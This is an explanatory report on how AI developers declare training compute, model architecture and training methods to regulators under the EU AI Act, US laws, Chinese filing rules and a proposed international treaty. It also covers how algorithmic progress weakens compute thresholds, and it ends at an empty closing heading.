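# Whether AI model architecture and training methods should be declared to regulators

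## What a training declaration is and what it could contain

A training declaration is a statement that an AI developer, or the state it works in, makes to an authority about a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. It can be as short as a single number or as long as the complete program. Developers already have to notify the European Commission of their largest models, and some proposals for an international halt on advanced AI training would require a declaration for any large run they still allowed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts, the public and policymakers know little about how developers build and test most of the advanced models, though some of this secrecy is necessary to protect trade secrets.

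### How a language model is made

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers, and this arrangement is the model's architecture. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model calculates which token is likely to come next. During training, a program compares each prediction with the real text, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a vast amount of text.

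A small model called OLMoE is a convenient example because its makers at the Allen Institute for AI and partner institutions published its parameters, data, code and logs. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 6.9 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains 64 small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token through only 8 of them. Each token therefore uses about 1.3 billion parameters, known as the active parameters. In a dense model, which is the older and simpler design, every token uses all the parameters. In the team's experiments, mixture-of-experts models trained about twice as fast as dense models with the same number of active parameters. However, OLMoE needs more memory than such a dense model, because the hardware has to hold all 6.9 billion parameters, including those a given token doesn't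 use.

Training had two phases. In pre-training, the team trained the model on 5.1 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, with some computer code, scientific papers and encyclopaedia articles. A pre-trained model continues text fluently but follows instructions poorly. In post-training, the team further adjusted the same parameters, using about 600,000 examples of instructions with good answers and then about 61,000 examples showing which of two answers is better. This comparatively short phase changed what the model could do. The model's score on a standard set of school mathematics problems rose from 3% before post-training to 40.5% after the instruction examples and 45.5% after the preference examples. The team thinks extra mathematics data explains much of the jump.

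Larger developers also use reinforcement learning and distillation. In reinforcement learning, the training program scores the model's outputs and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In distillation, a model trains on the answers of a stronger one.

A model's context length is the number of tokens it can take into account at once. In OLMoE's training data, 4.06 trillion tokens correspond to 3.53 trillion words. At that rate, a context length of 100,000 tokens would hold about 87,000 words, roughly the length of a novel.

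### Why regulators count compute

Chips carry out training as a huge number of additions and multiplications. One such step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total over a run is the run's training compute. A common rule of thumb puts it at six FLOP for every active parameter and every token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. For OLMoE's pre-training that gives

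6 × 1.3 billion × 5.1 trillion ≈ 4 × 10²² FLOP.

Using the total parameters in the formula instead would give a figure five times too high. The run is small by industry standards. GPT-4 was the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 250 times this run's compute, and about 30 models had passed that mark by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its proposed treaty. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe.

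Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. An Nvidia A100, an AI chip from 2020, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed. OLMoE's pre-training would therefore take about 210 of these chips a week, and more in practice, because no run keeps its chips fully busy. An inspector who knows the number of chips, their speed and the hours they worked can make this estimate without knowing anything about the model's design.

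*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of using training compute as the measure. Developers can estimate compute before a run starts, and already do so to book chips and plan budgets. Cloud companies that rent out the chips can confirm the figure without access to the architecture or the data. Compute also tracks cost, so a compute threshold keeps small firms and universities out of scope. At the optimistic rental prices the paper assumed in 2024, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million. A developer that cuts compute to stay under a limit without changing its methods ends up with a weaker model.

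The specialised chips are scarce, and a data centre with thousands of them is hard to hide. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers whether inspectors could track some other ingredient of training. It finds that electricity has too many other uses, and that data and algorithms take up too little physical space.

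But compute is a crude measure of danger, as Heim and Koessler say. It correlates with how well a model predicts text, which correlates with what the model can do, which correlates with the risk it poses, but each correlation is loose. They therefore propose using compute as a first filter, then testing the model itself to decide which safeguards to require.

A declaration of training compute requires a decision about what to count. Heim and Koessler would leave out post-training because it usually took about 1% of the compute of pre-training, although they also cite estimates that post-training and similar enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. EU legislators meant the count to include post-training. Experience since then supports the legislators' choice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability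 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

### A halt with exceptions

Declarations would matter most if states agreed to stop all training above a certain amount of compute because they feared what the next models might be able to do. States would probably still want to allow some large runs, for instance to build a medical model or test safety techniques. Each exempted run would need permission from a verifying body, which receives declarations and checks them.

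*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP, with exceptions, and requires advance approval for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. That range includes OLMoE, a model few people would call dangerous.

An applicant would submit its declaration, wait, and then train under observation. The verifying body would have to judge whether the training run is what the applicant claims, and whether it might produce a model much more capable than the stated purpose needs. It could not judge either from a FLOP figure alone, so the declaration would need to include other information.

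### Five levels of detail

It helps to sort declarations by how much they give away. Each level in the table includes everything in the levels above it.

| Level | What the developer declares | What this would be for OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute only | The total FLOP of the run | About 4 × 10²² |
| 2. Coarse architecture | The type of model and a size range | A mixture-of-experts language model with 5 to 10 billion parameters |
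| 3. Full configuration | Exact parameter counts, layers, experts, context length | 6.9 billion parameters, 1.3 billion active, 8 of 64 experts per token, and so on |
| 4. Written account of the training methods | A description of the data, the training objectives and the post-training | Filtered web text, code and papers; then instruction examples; then preference examples |
| 5. Training code | The programs that carry out the run | The code that the team published |

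At level 1, a regulator learns very little about the model. The same 4 × 10²² FLOP could also train a dense model of 6.9 billion parameters on just under a trillion tokens, which would cost more to run. A level 2 declaration distinguishes the two models.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a confidential national register in which developers would enter a model's size, its compute, the amount, type and origin of its data, and a high-level description of its architecture. This is close to level 2, but it reaches slightly into level 3 because developers would give the number of parameters rather than a range. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips that could provide evidence of how they are used, has a similar short list. The developer would attest to compute, quantity of data and number of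 parameters, and possibly to the amount of reinforcement learning.

With the full configuration from level 3, an engineer could build an untrained copy of the model, with every layer and expert in place. What it then learned would depend on the data and the training process, which declarations start to cover at level 4. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) want developers to describe, for current and upcoming runs, how they collect and filter data, what human feedback they use, and their training objectives and techniques.

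Scher and colleagues propose level 5. Their draft calls for all the training code before a run begins, as well as all the training data, because code is hard to assess without knowing what data it will process.

Some details could fit in more than one level. OLMoE's training objective includes a term, with a weight of 0.01, that discourages the router from overusing a few experts. That weight could count as configuration or as method. The distinction between levels 3 and 4 is still useful, because most of the numbers in a configuration describe the finished model, while an account of methods describes how to make it.

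### Declaring, disclosing and verifying

People arguing about "transparency" in AI often fail to separate four questions: what a developer declares, who receives the declaration, when they receive it, and whether anyone checks it. The five levels cover only what the developer declares.

The recipient may be the public, the developer's customers, a national regulator or an international body. Muennighoff and colleagues disclosed OLMoE to the public, at level 5. Few companies would do that with a leading model, and few regulatory proposals ask them to. Customers who build products on a model want to know its context length and known faults, and have little use for the recipe. Kolt and colleagues, some of them Google DeepMind staff, propose that descriptions of architecture and training techniques go only to government, while findings about risks and safeguards also go to outside experts and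 to other developers that contribute their own reports. They concede that this division is hard to maintain, because a technique for making a model behave well can also make it more capable. In what follows, "declare" means to report to an authority in confidence, and "disclose publicly" means to publish.

Under a halt, a verifying body can refuse or amend a training run only if the developer declares it before it starts. The developer must also report changes during the run, since such adjustments are common. McKernon and colleagues propose registration before a model is publicly released, which would be too late for a halt because training may have ended months earlier. Their aim is for governments to know which models exist, and they attach no licence to registration.

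A declaration is also only a claim. Baker and colleagues use "declare" for confidential self-reporting and "verify" for checking that the reports are correct and complete. If a developer declared a run with OLMoE's figures, inspectors would want evidence that this computation produced the model in front of them. They would also have to compare the run with the rules, because an honest declaration can describe a forbidden run. They would then need to know what else the developer's chips were doing in the same months, and whether the developer had other chips that it never declared. Extra detail in the declaration helps with the first two checks but does not reveal an undeclared data centre.

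Baker and colleagues designed their verification methods for activities that occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 Nvidia H100 chips, a newer model than the A100, could perform 4 × 10²² FLOP in about a month. A run like OLMoE's is therefore far smaller than the activities Baker and colleagues' methods cover, but well within the range Scher and colleagues want to inspect. This is one reason the draft treaty relies on inspectors who are physically present.

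Developers could let others check their code, data and parameters without letting them keep a copy. Baker and colleagues propose that developers report this information through secure hardware that reveals little more than whether they complied, though much of that technology does not yet exist in a form that rival states could trust. They worry less about declarations of who owns which chips, because a competitor can do little with a list of data centres. A declaration of how the chips are used is more sensitive, because at its fullest it contains the parameters and algorithms that an AI company's business depends on.

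A regulator that counts only compute will miss better methods that get more capability out of the same number of operations. But a record of those methods is worth stealing, and a body that collected such records from every developer would hold more of them than any single company does. The dispute is over how many of the five levels developers should have to declare.

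## What current laws and treaty proposals require

The European Union has the most detailed rules in force on what AI developers must record about a model's design and training. American state laws focus on safety plans and accidents, and China's filing system on services that reach the public. The most demanding texts are a US Senate bill and MIRI's draft treaty, both of which would give officials access to the code.

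### The EU's documentation file

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The Commission's guidelines include a threshold of 10²³ FLOP for this category, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" and adds duties. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass that higher threshold. OLMoE, at 4 × 10²² FLOP, falls below both thresholds.

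Annex XI of the AI Act lists what a developer must have on file for the authorities, and Annex XII lists what it must give to "downstream providers", the companies that build products on the model. Both include "the architecture and number of parameters". Annex XI also requires the "training methodologies and techniques", the key design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is designed to optimise for, and the training compute. Annex XII requires none of these, but it does include the context length and the type, origin and curation of the training data. EU legislators therefore treated size, architecture and context length as things a customer may know, and kept training methods for the authorities.

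Neither annex states how precise an answer must be. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drew up in 2025, is more specific. Signing is voluntary, and signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The code's transparency chapter, from a working group under Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani, contains a Model Documentation Form. Boxes beside each entry show whether the answer may go to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models), national authorities or downstream providers.

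The Form recommends 20 words to describe the architecture and gives the example "a transformer architecture", the standard design for language models. The AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers may all see this entry. The Form recommends another 100 words for the key design specifications. Only the AI Office gets the total number of parameters, to at least two significant figures, while national authorities and downstream providers get one of eight ranges. If OLMoE's makers had to fill in the Form, they would give the AI Office 6.9 × 10⁹ and downstream providers "5B–15B". The highest range is "more than 1 trillion", which doesn't show how far above 1 trillion a model is.

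The Form has no entry for active parameters, the number of experts or the number of layers. The AI Office could still work out the first of these roughly, because it also receives the training compute and the number of training tokens, each to two significant figures. For OLMoE, the rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token gives

4.0 × 10²² ÷ (6 × 5.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁹ active parameters.

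The developer also states how much computation the finished model needs for a sample task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, which allows a cross-check. At two FLOP per active parameter per token, OLMoE would need about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Both estimates are approximate, and the first is wrong if the developer trained on its data several times without saying so. But they show that a few harmless-looking totals can reveal part of a configuration the developer never declared.

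The Form asks for about 400 words on the training process and another 200 on the reasons for the main choices. The AI Office and national authorities may see these answers, but downstream providers may not. In the Form's example, the developer starts from random parameters, trains the model to predict the next word in one pass over a large body of text, and then post-trains it on human preferences. Dozens of models would fit that description. The Form spans several of the five levels set out earlier, since it asks for coarse architecture, one exact number from the full configuration, and a written account of methods short enough to leave out most of what a rival would want.

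The file is also more a record than a declaration, because the AI Office sees it only on request. The developer completes it when putting the model on the market and keeps it for ten years afterwards. The Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, and can ask only for the items it strictly needs. The authorities must then keep the information confidential.

### New architectures and the Model Report

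Signatories whose models pose systemic risk also write a Model Report, and this is where EU practice comes closest to asking for secrets. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The report has to help the Office judge whether the model changes the wider landscape of risk. The Code's examples of relevant information include:

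- scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve capabilities (a scaling law is a formula relating a model's performance to its size, data or compute);
- a summary of any new architecture that materially improves efficiency or capabilities on the state of the art;
- training techniques that make distributed training materially more efficient or feasible.

Distributed training splits a training run across separate sites. Better techniques for doing this would make a large run easier to hide, since inspectors rely on finding big concentrations of chips.

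These examples focus on novelty, so a developer that has found a much more efficient architecture is expected to summarise what sets it apart, while the developer of a conventional model has little to write. A signatory has some room to disclose less, since the items are only examples and a "summary of the characteristics" can be brief. However, the drafters evidently thought the information urgent. Even if the AI Office lets a developer deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, the developer must still send an interim version containing this part without delay.

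Signatories must also keep a detailed description of the architecture ready for the AI Office. This description has no suggested word limit and could amount to the full configuration. Signatories publish a summarised version of the report, from which they may remove sensitive commercial information.

These requirements give little help to a regulator who wants to stop a dangerous training run. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and the documentation is not due until the model is released on the market. Only the notification can arrive during training, and it needs to contain little more than evidence that the model meets the threshold.

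### The Commission's first requests

The documentation duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Since then, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce risks, fine the developer up to 3% of global turnover, and restrict or recall the model, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Under Article 92 of the Act, access for an evaluation can include source code. EU law therefore already provides a route to level 5, but only for an investigation into a particular model. The Commission describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice" and intends to use its formal powers when discussions are not enough.

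The European Commission's AI Office used its power to demand information within a month of gaining it. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. Accounts differ on how much force they had. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says companies have a legal duty to answer but risk a fine for silence only after a second request. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says such requests are legally binding and that ignoring one can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

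The Commission has the widest right of any regulator to ask about model design, but it asked mainly about security when it first used that power. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright and the summaries of training data that the Act requires them to publish. MLex reported that a Commission spokesman described the requests as covering safety, security and how companies train their models. The fuller accounts in Euractiv and Mondaq suggest that "how companies train their models" referred to copyright and data, and they mention no question about architecture, parameter counts or training techniques. By October the Commission was reviewing the replies and had not announced any breach, according to Arab48.

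### The United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and puts its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must publish a report that gives the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and summarizes their risk assessments. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. None of these disclosures has to include architecture, parameter counts or training methods.

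New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. It covers developers' safety protocols and the incidents they must report, and a company could comply fully without revealing anything about how its model works.

The federal government briefly required broader reporting. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ FLOP if the data were mainly biological sequences. Companies had to report current and planned training activities, who held the model's parameters, how the parameters were protected, and the results of adversarial safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making these reports quarterly, but it had not finalised the rule when the order was revoked. The order did not list architecture or training methods as separate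 items. Because it covered planned training, however, it was more useful for controlling runs than the state laws that followed. Its lower threshold for biological models also shows that even one coarse fact about the data can change which runs a regulator examines.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go much further. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. On request, developers would have to supply materials that could include the system's code, training data, parameters, and detailed information about its training and architecture. A developer that refused could not lawfully deploy the system. This is level 5 plus the finished model, and it would mean a single department could obtain the designs of all the leading American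 companies. Because the ban applies only to deployment, a developer could finish training before the department looked at anything.

### China

In China, a developer's duty to file depends on whether its service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, not on training compute. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms have this capacity have had to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launching a service. They must give the company's name, the form of the service, its field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report, and the text that the regulator may publish. Rules of August 2023 extended the filing duty to generative AI services with the same potential influence and added a security assessment.

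The 2023 rules also come closer to requiring a declaration of methods. When the authorities inspect a generative service, its provider must explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its rules for labelling data, and the mechanism of its algorithms. The level of technical detail required depends on the inspectors. The system exists mainly to control what services show the public, and a laboratory that trained a very large model without offering it to anyone would not have to file anything under these rules.

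### A national register

The register that McKernon and colleagues propose would require less information than the EU does, but the government would receive it automatically. Besides the items mentioned earlier, developers would enter general information about their hardware, their security standards, the results of their own tests, and how they monitor a model after release. They would confirm or correct each entry twice a year. Governments would set the registration threshold above the models that existed in September 2024, so the register would start with the next generation.

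The proposal relies mainly on customers for enforcement. Businesses that use a leading model would have to check that it is registered, so an unregistered model would lose its market, and fines set as a share of turnover would back this up. McKernon and colleagues base the idea on familiar systems such as the EU's chemicals register, which covers every substance that a company makes or imports in quantities above a tonne a year. The approach works for products, but it gives a government no control over a model that its developer trains for its own use, which is one of the cases that would matter most under a halt.

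### Article IV of the draft treaty

Article IV of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires advance approval for smaller runs above 10²² FLOP. It also bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty.

The top threshold is a little below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. The separate limit on post-training covers the 50 to 100 models that had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these models, so a treaty could not recall them, but it could try to stop people from improving them substantially. The bottom threshold fits the draft's hardware rules, which allow people to keep up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. Scher and colleagues estimate that those chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two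 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

The draft would also prevent developers from lowering their operation count by switching number formats. Chips can calculate with more or less precise numbers, and an operation on more precise numbers does more work. Developers would have to count either the actual operations or the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever total is higher.

Before a run above 10²² FLOP starts, the state where it will take place must report it to the treaty's verifying body, the Coalition Technical Body. The report must include the full code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and the body can ask for any other document. The report has no separate entries for parameter counts, experts or context length, but a competent reader can find these in the code. Inspectors from the United States and China, working on site under supervised access, must both approve the run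 in writing. They also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list.

After the verifying body approves a training run, the developer may make small changes that the body agreed to in advance, and reports each one as it happens. The body can ask for checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training) and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. No law now in force gives a regulator comparable powers over a run in progress.

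The article's fourth paragraph lets the verifying body authorise "carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. The United States and China can each veto a carveout. A carveout can let a run exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or make approval the normal outcome for runs between the two main thresholds. Since the duty to report covers every run above 10²² FLOP, an exempted run would still appear to require reporting the same code and data as any other.

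The draft is weaker on what justifies the exemption. A medical model qualifies because of its purpose, but the mandatory report includes no statement of purpose or forecast of the model's capabilities. The body could demand both under its general power to ask for documents, but the treaty would be better if it required them for exempted runs, because inspectors could then compare the code with the stated purpose.

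### What developers publish unasked

Compulsory declarations would add little where developers already publish their designs, as some do. DeepSeek disclosed that V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and anyone who downloads an open model can examine its configuration. Developers of closed models tend to reveal much less. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture, size, training compute and training method from its 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety.

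The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on how much they disclose about their main models. The average score in the December 2025 edition was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall may reflect new questions and newly included companies, so the decline in transparency is less certain than the differences between companies. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. A regulator that relied on published information would therefore have good records for a few cooperative firms and could lack even the compute figure for others.

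A legal duty to publish does not ensure disclosure by itself. The AI Act requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but according to Euractiv, many had supplied only sketchy summaries or none. This suggests that a system of declarations needs a penalty for not declaring from the start.

### The cost of complying

The main business objection is that paperwork favours large companies. Matt Perault argues this in *AI Model Facts*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with a stake in the outcome because it invests in AI start-ups. He says penalties for mistakes make every disclosure expensive, because a company has to pay people to check it. A large company can give the job to its lawyers, while a start-up may not have any. If each American state requires different disclosures, the costs multiply and the market becomes more concentrated.

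Perault also argues that the US Constitution limits what the government can make companies disclose. American courts generally allow it to compel commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not "unduly burdensome". A federal appeals court blocked a California law that made companies write assessments of the risks their services posed to children. Perault notes that the court applied the limit even to reports that only the government would see, so confidentiality would not make an excessive requirement constitutional. As an alternative, he suggests a short public fact sheet that leaves out architecture and training methods and gives the model's release date, the date its training data end, its languages, the company's location, its terms of service and some standard test scores.

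To limit the cost to developers, McKernon and colleagues propose a register that would ask only for the information it needs, draw mostly on what developers already have, and follow international standards so that companies need not prepare a different report for each country. Developers could also group related models and keep full entries only for the most capable ones.

This reply is convincing for the lower levels of detail. A company that has trained a large model knows its parameter count, its compute and its number of training tokens. Even the EU's Form, which covers much more than the register would, comes to about 3,000 words if a developer writes the recommended amount in every box. That is a small task for a company that can afford a 10²⁵ FLOP training run, and the thresholds in American law are ten times higher. The constitutional argument is also weaker here, because a parameter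 count is a plain fact. It would be stronger against a demand for predictions about what a model might do.

The objection to Article IV is much stronger. At the optimistic 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, a run of 10²² FLOP costs about $7,000, which a university group or a very small company could afford. Under the draft, that group would have to open all its code and data to inspection and wait for American and Chinese inspectors to visit and sign. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would burden industry, but think this is justified to avoid a catastrophe. Someone who shares their view of the danger may agree. But the burden is heavy because the draft combines level 5 with a very low threshold. A treaty could instead require full code only from larger or exempted runs, and a shorter declaration from the rest.

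### The instruments compared

In the table, "level" refers to the five levels of detail, from compute only (1) to training code (5).

| Instrument | Trigger | Recipient and timing | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: notification | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Commission, within two weeks of the developer knowing | 1 |
| EU AI Act: documentation, using the Code's Form | General-purpose model, with a guideline of 10²³ FLOP | AI Office on request, once the model is on the market; a shorter version for downstream providers | 2, plus the exact parameter total and a short account of methods |
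| EU Code: Model Report and supporting file (voluntary) | Model with systemic risk | AI Office, by market release; detailed architecture on request | Up to 3, plus summaries of new techniques |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Public, at release; incidents to a state office | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Largest models | Public and state authorities | None |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for biological data | Federal government, for current and planned training | About 1 |
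| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Department of Energy on request, as a condition of deployment | 5, plus the model's parameters |
| Chinese algorithm filing | Service that can influence the public | Cyberspace Administration, within ten working days of launch | Type of algorithm; more on inspection |
| National register proposed by McKernon and colleagues | Models beyond the 2024 generation | National government, before public release | 2, plus the parameter count |
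| Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues | More than 10²² FLOP | International verifying body, before training starts | 5, plus all training data |

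## Whether algorithmic progress makes compute an inadequate measure

A limit on training compute restrains capability only while training methods stay much the same. Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with less compute, so a training run too small to produce a dangerous model today may be large enough in a few years. How soon depends on the rate of improvement, which nobody has measured well.

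### Effective compute

Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods that reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. Effective compute combines the size of a run with the quality of its methods:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the methods.

Algorithmic efficiency is relative to a reference year or method. Suppose developers in 2026 need a third of the compute they needed in 2025 for the same result. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026 then has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025 terms, but only the 10²⁴ counts towards a legal threshold.

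The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, because part of the gain comes from data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, suggests in its essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* that better data may explain most of the gain. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks developers care about. Distillation can save even more compute. DistilBERT, a small model that learned from a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capability and needed about 3% of its training compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train BERT, although DistilBERT could not have been distilled without BERT.

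### Estimates of the rate

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard historical estimate of how quickly algorithmic progress reduces the need for compute. It used more than 200 evaluations of how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted two standard collections of text. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year (range about 1.8 to 5.3). The estimate covers only pre-training, so it misses the improvements in post-training that have since become important.

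Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to cover a wider range of abilities. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability score per model, and then assumed that

C = k log F + b,

where C is the capability score and F the training compute in FLOP. The number k is the amount by which capability rises with compute, and b stands for the quality of the methods. To find k, they needed models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same recipe. Only three families had enough public data, namely Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so better methods did the same work each year as multiplying compute by

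exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

This result depends heavily on which models are used. Llama 2 alone gives 4 times a year and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, and the team could not explain the difference. Across the three families, the plausible range is 1 to 50. The central estimate also rises to about 9 if one follows the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable ones.

In the same calculation, capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 points a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and better methods accounted for about 0.3 points of that. As a rough estimate, progress would continue at more than half its recent pace if compute stopped growing, although the contribution from methods could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 points a year.

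MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to reproduce a capability falls once one developer has reached it. This should be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know that the goal is achievable and can train on the leader's outputs. For each of a series of capability levels, MIRI fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. For models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year and a weighted average of nearly 60. After also considering other studies, MIRI estimates a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

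Some of those lines rest on only two or three models, and the rates for single capability levels range from 2 to about 30,000 times a year. One line starts with xAI's Grok 3. According to the estimates, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute, a difference that a week of research can't explain. A critic who commented on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* added that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the tests. But both sides forecast that the compute needed for one recent capability level would fall much faster than the historical rate. The critic expected it to fall by a factor of about 13 in a year, and MIRI expected a factor of 20.

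The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model performed better and took roughly a tenth of the compute to train. But it cost more to use because it produces many more tokens for each answer, which offset some of the saving in training.

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.1 to 300 times a year, according to Epoch AI's essay. They vary partly because developers often don't publish their training compute and because tests become too easy within a year or two. The estimates also depend on the model used to produce them. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time, and relaxing that assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower. The essay's author, who worked on that study, now guesses about 10 times a year for all of training, with an 80%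 interval from 2 to 50.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of algorithmic progress that nearly agree, at 3 to 4 times a year. One is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another is based on the price of using models, so the agreement is weaker than it looks. Still, several different approaches point to a gain of at least a few times a year, while the evidence for 60 times a year is much weaker.

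### Gains that depend on scale

All these rates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with old and new methods. A modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an LSTM, the design that transformers replaced, at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the trend continued to 10²³ FLOP, the gain would exceed 20,000 times, equivalent to 2.2 times a year.

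Two changes account for nearly all of this gain. The move from LSTMs to transformers provided 72% of it, measured on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of compute. Most of the rest came from "Chinchilla rebalancing", which means training a smaller model on more data with the same amount of compute. Most of the other innovations the team tested helped equally at every scale and added up to less than a factor of 10, according to the team's summary, *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

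The team trained no LSTM above 10¹⁷ FLOP, a millionth of the compute at which the 20,000-fold figure applies, so that figure is a long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates the transformer's advantage at large scale to be only 10 to 50 times. The experiments also leave out better data and post-training. But the basic finding, that some methods help more in larger training runs, fits what engineers have seen with other designs.

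It matters a great deal for a halt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts two simple formulas, with A for the quality of algorithms and T for training compute. The usual one is

C = A × T,

so better algorithms raise capability even if compute stays fixed. An extreme alternative is

C = min(A, T) × T,

where better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, a developer needs more compute to benefit from them. If the world were close to the second formula, a cap on compute would slow algorithmic progress as well, and a threshold would last much longer than the yearly rates suggest.

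The same work offers another explanation for the finding, which is that researchers may have developed methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. Under a cap, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that suit small ones. A regulator therefore can't assume that the cap will stay effective on its own, especially as gains from better data may not depend on scale in the same way.

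### How quickly a threshold loses its force

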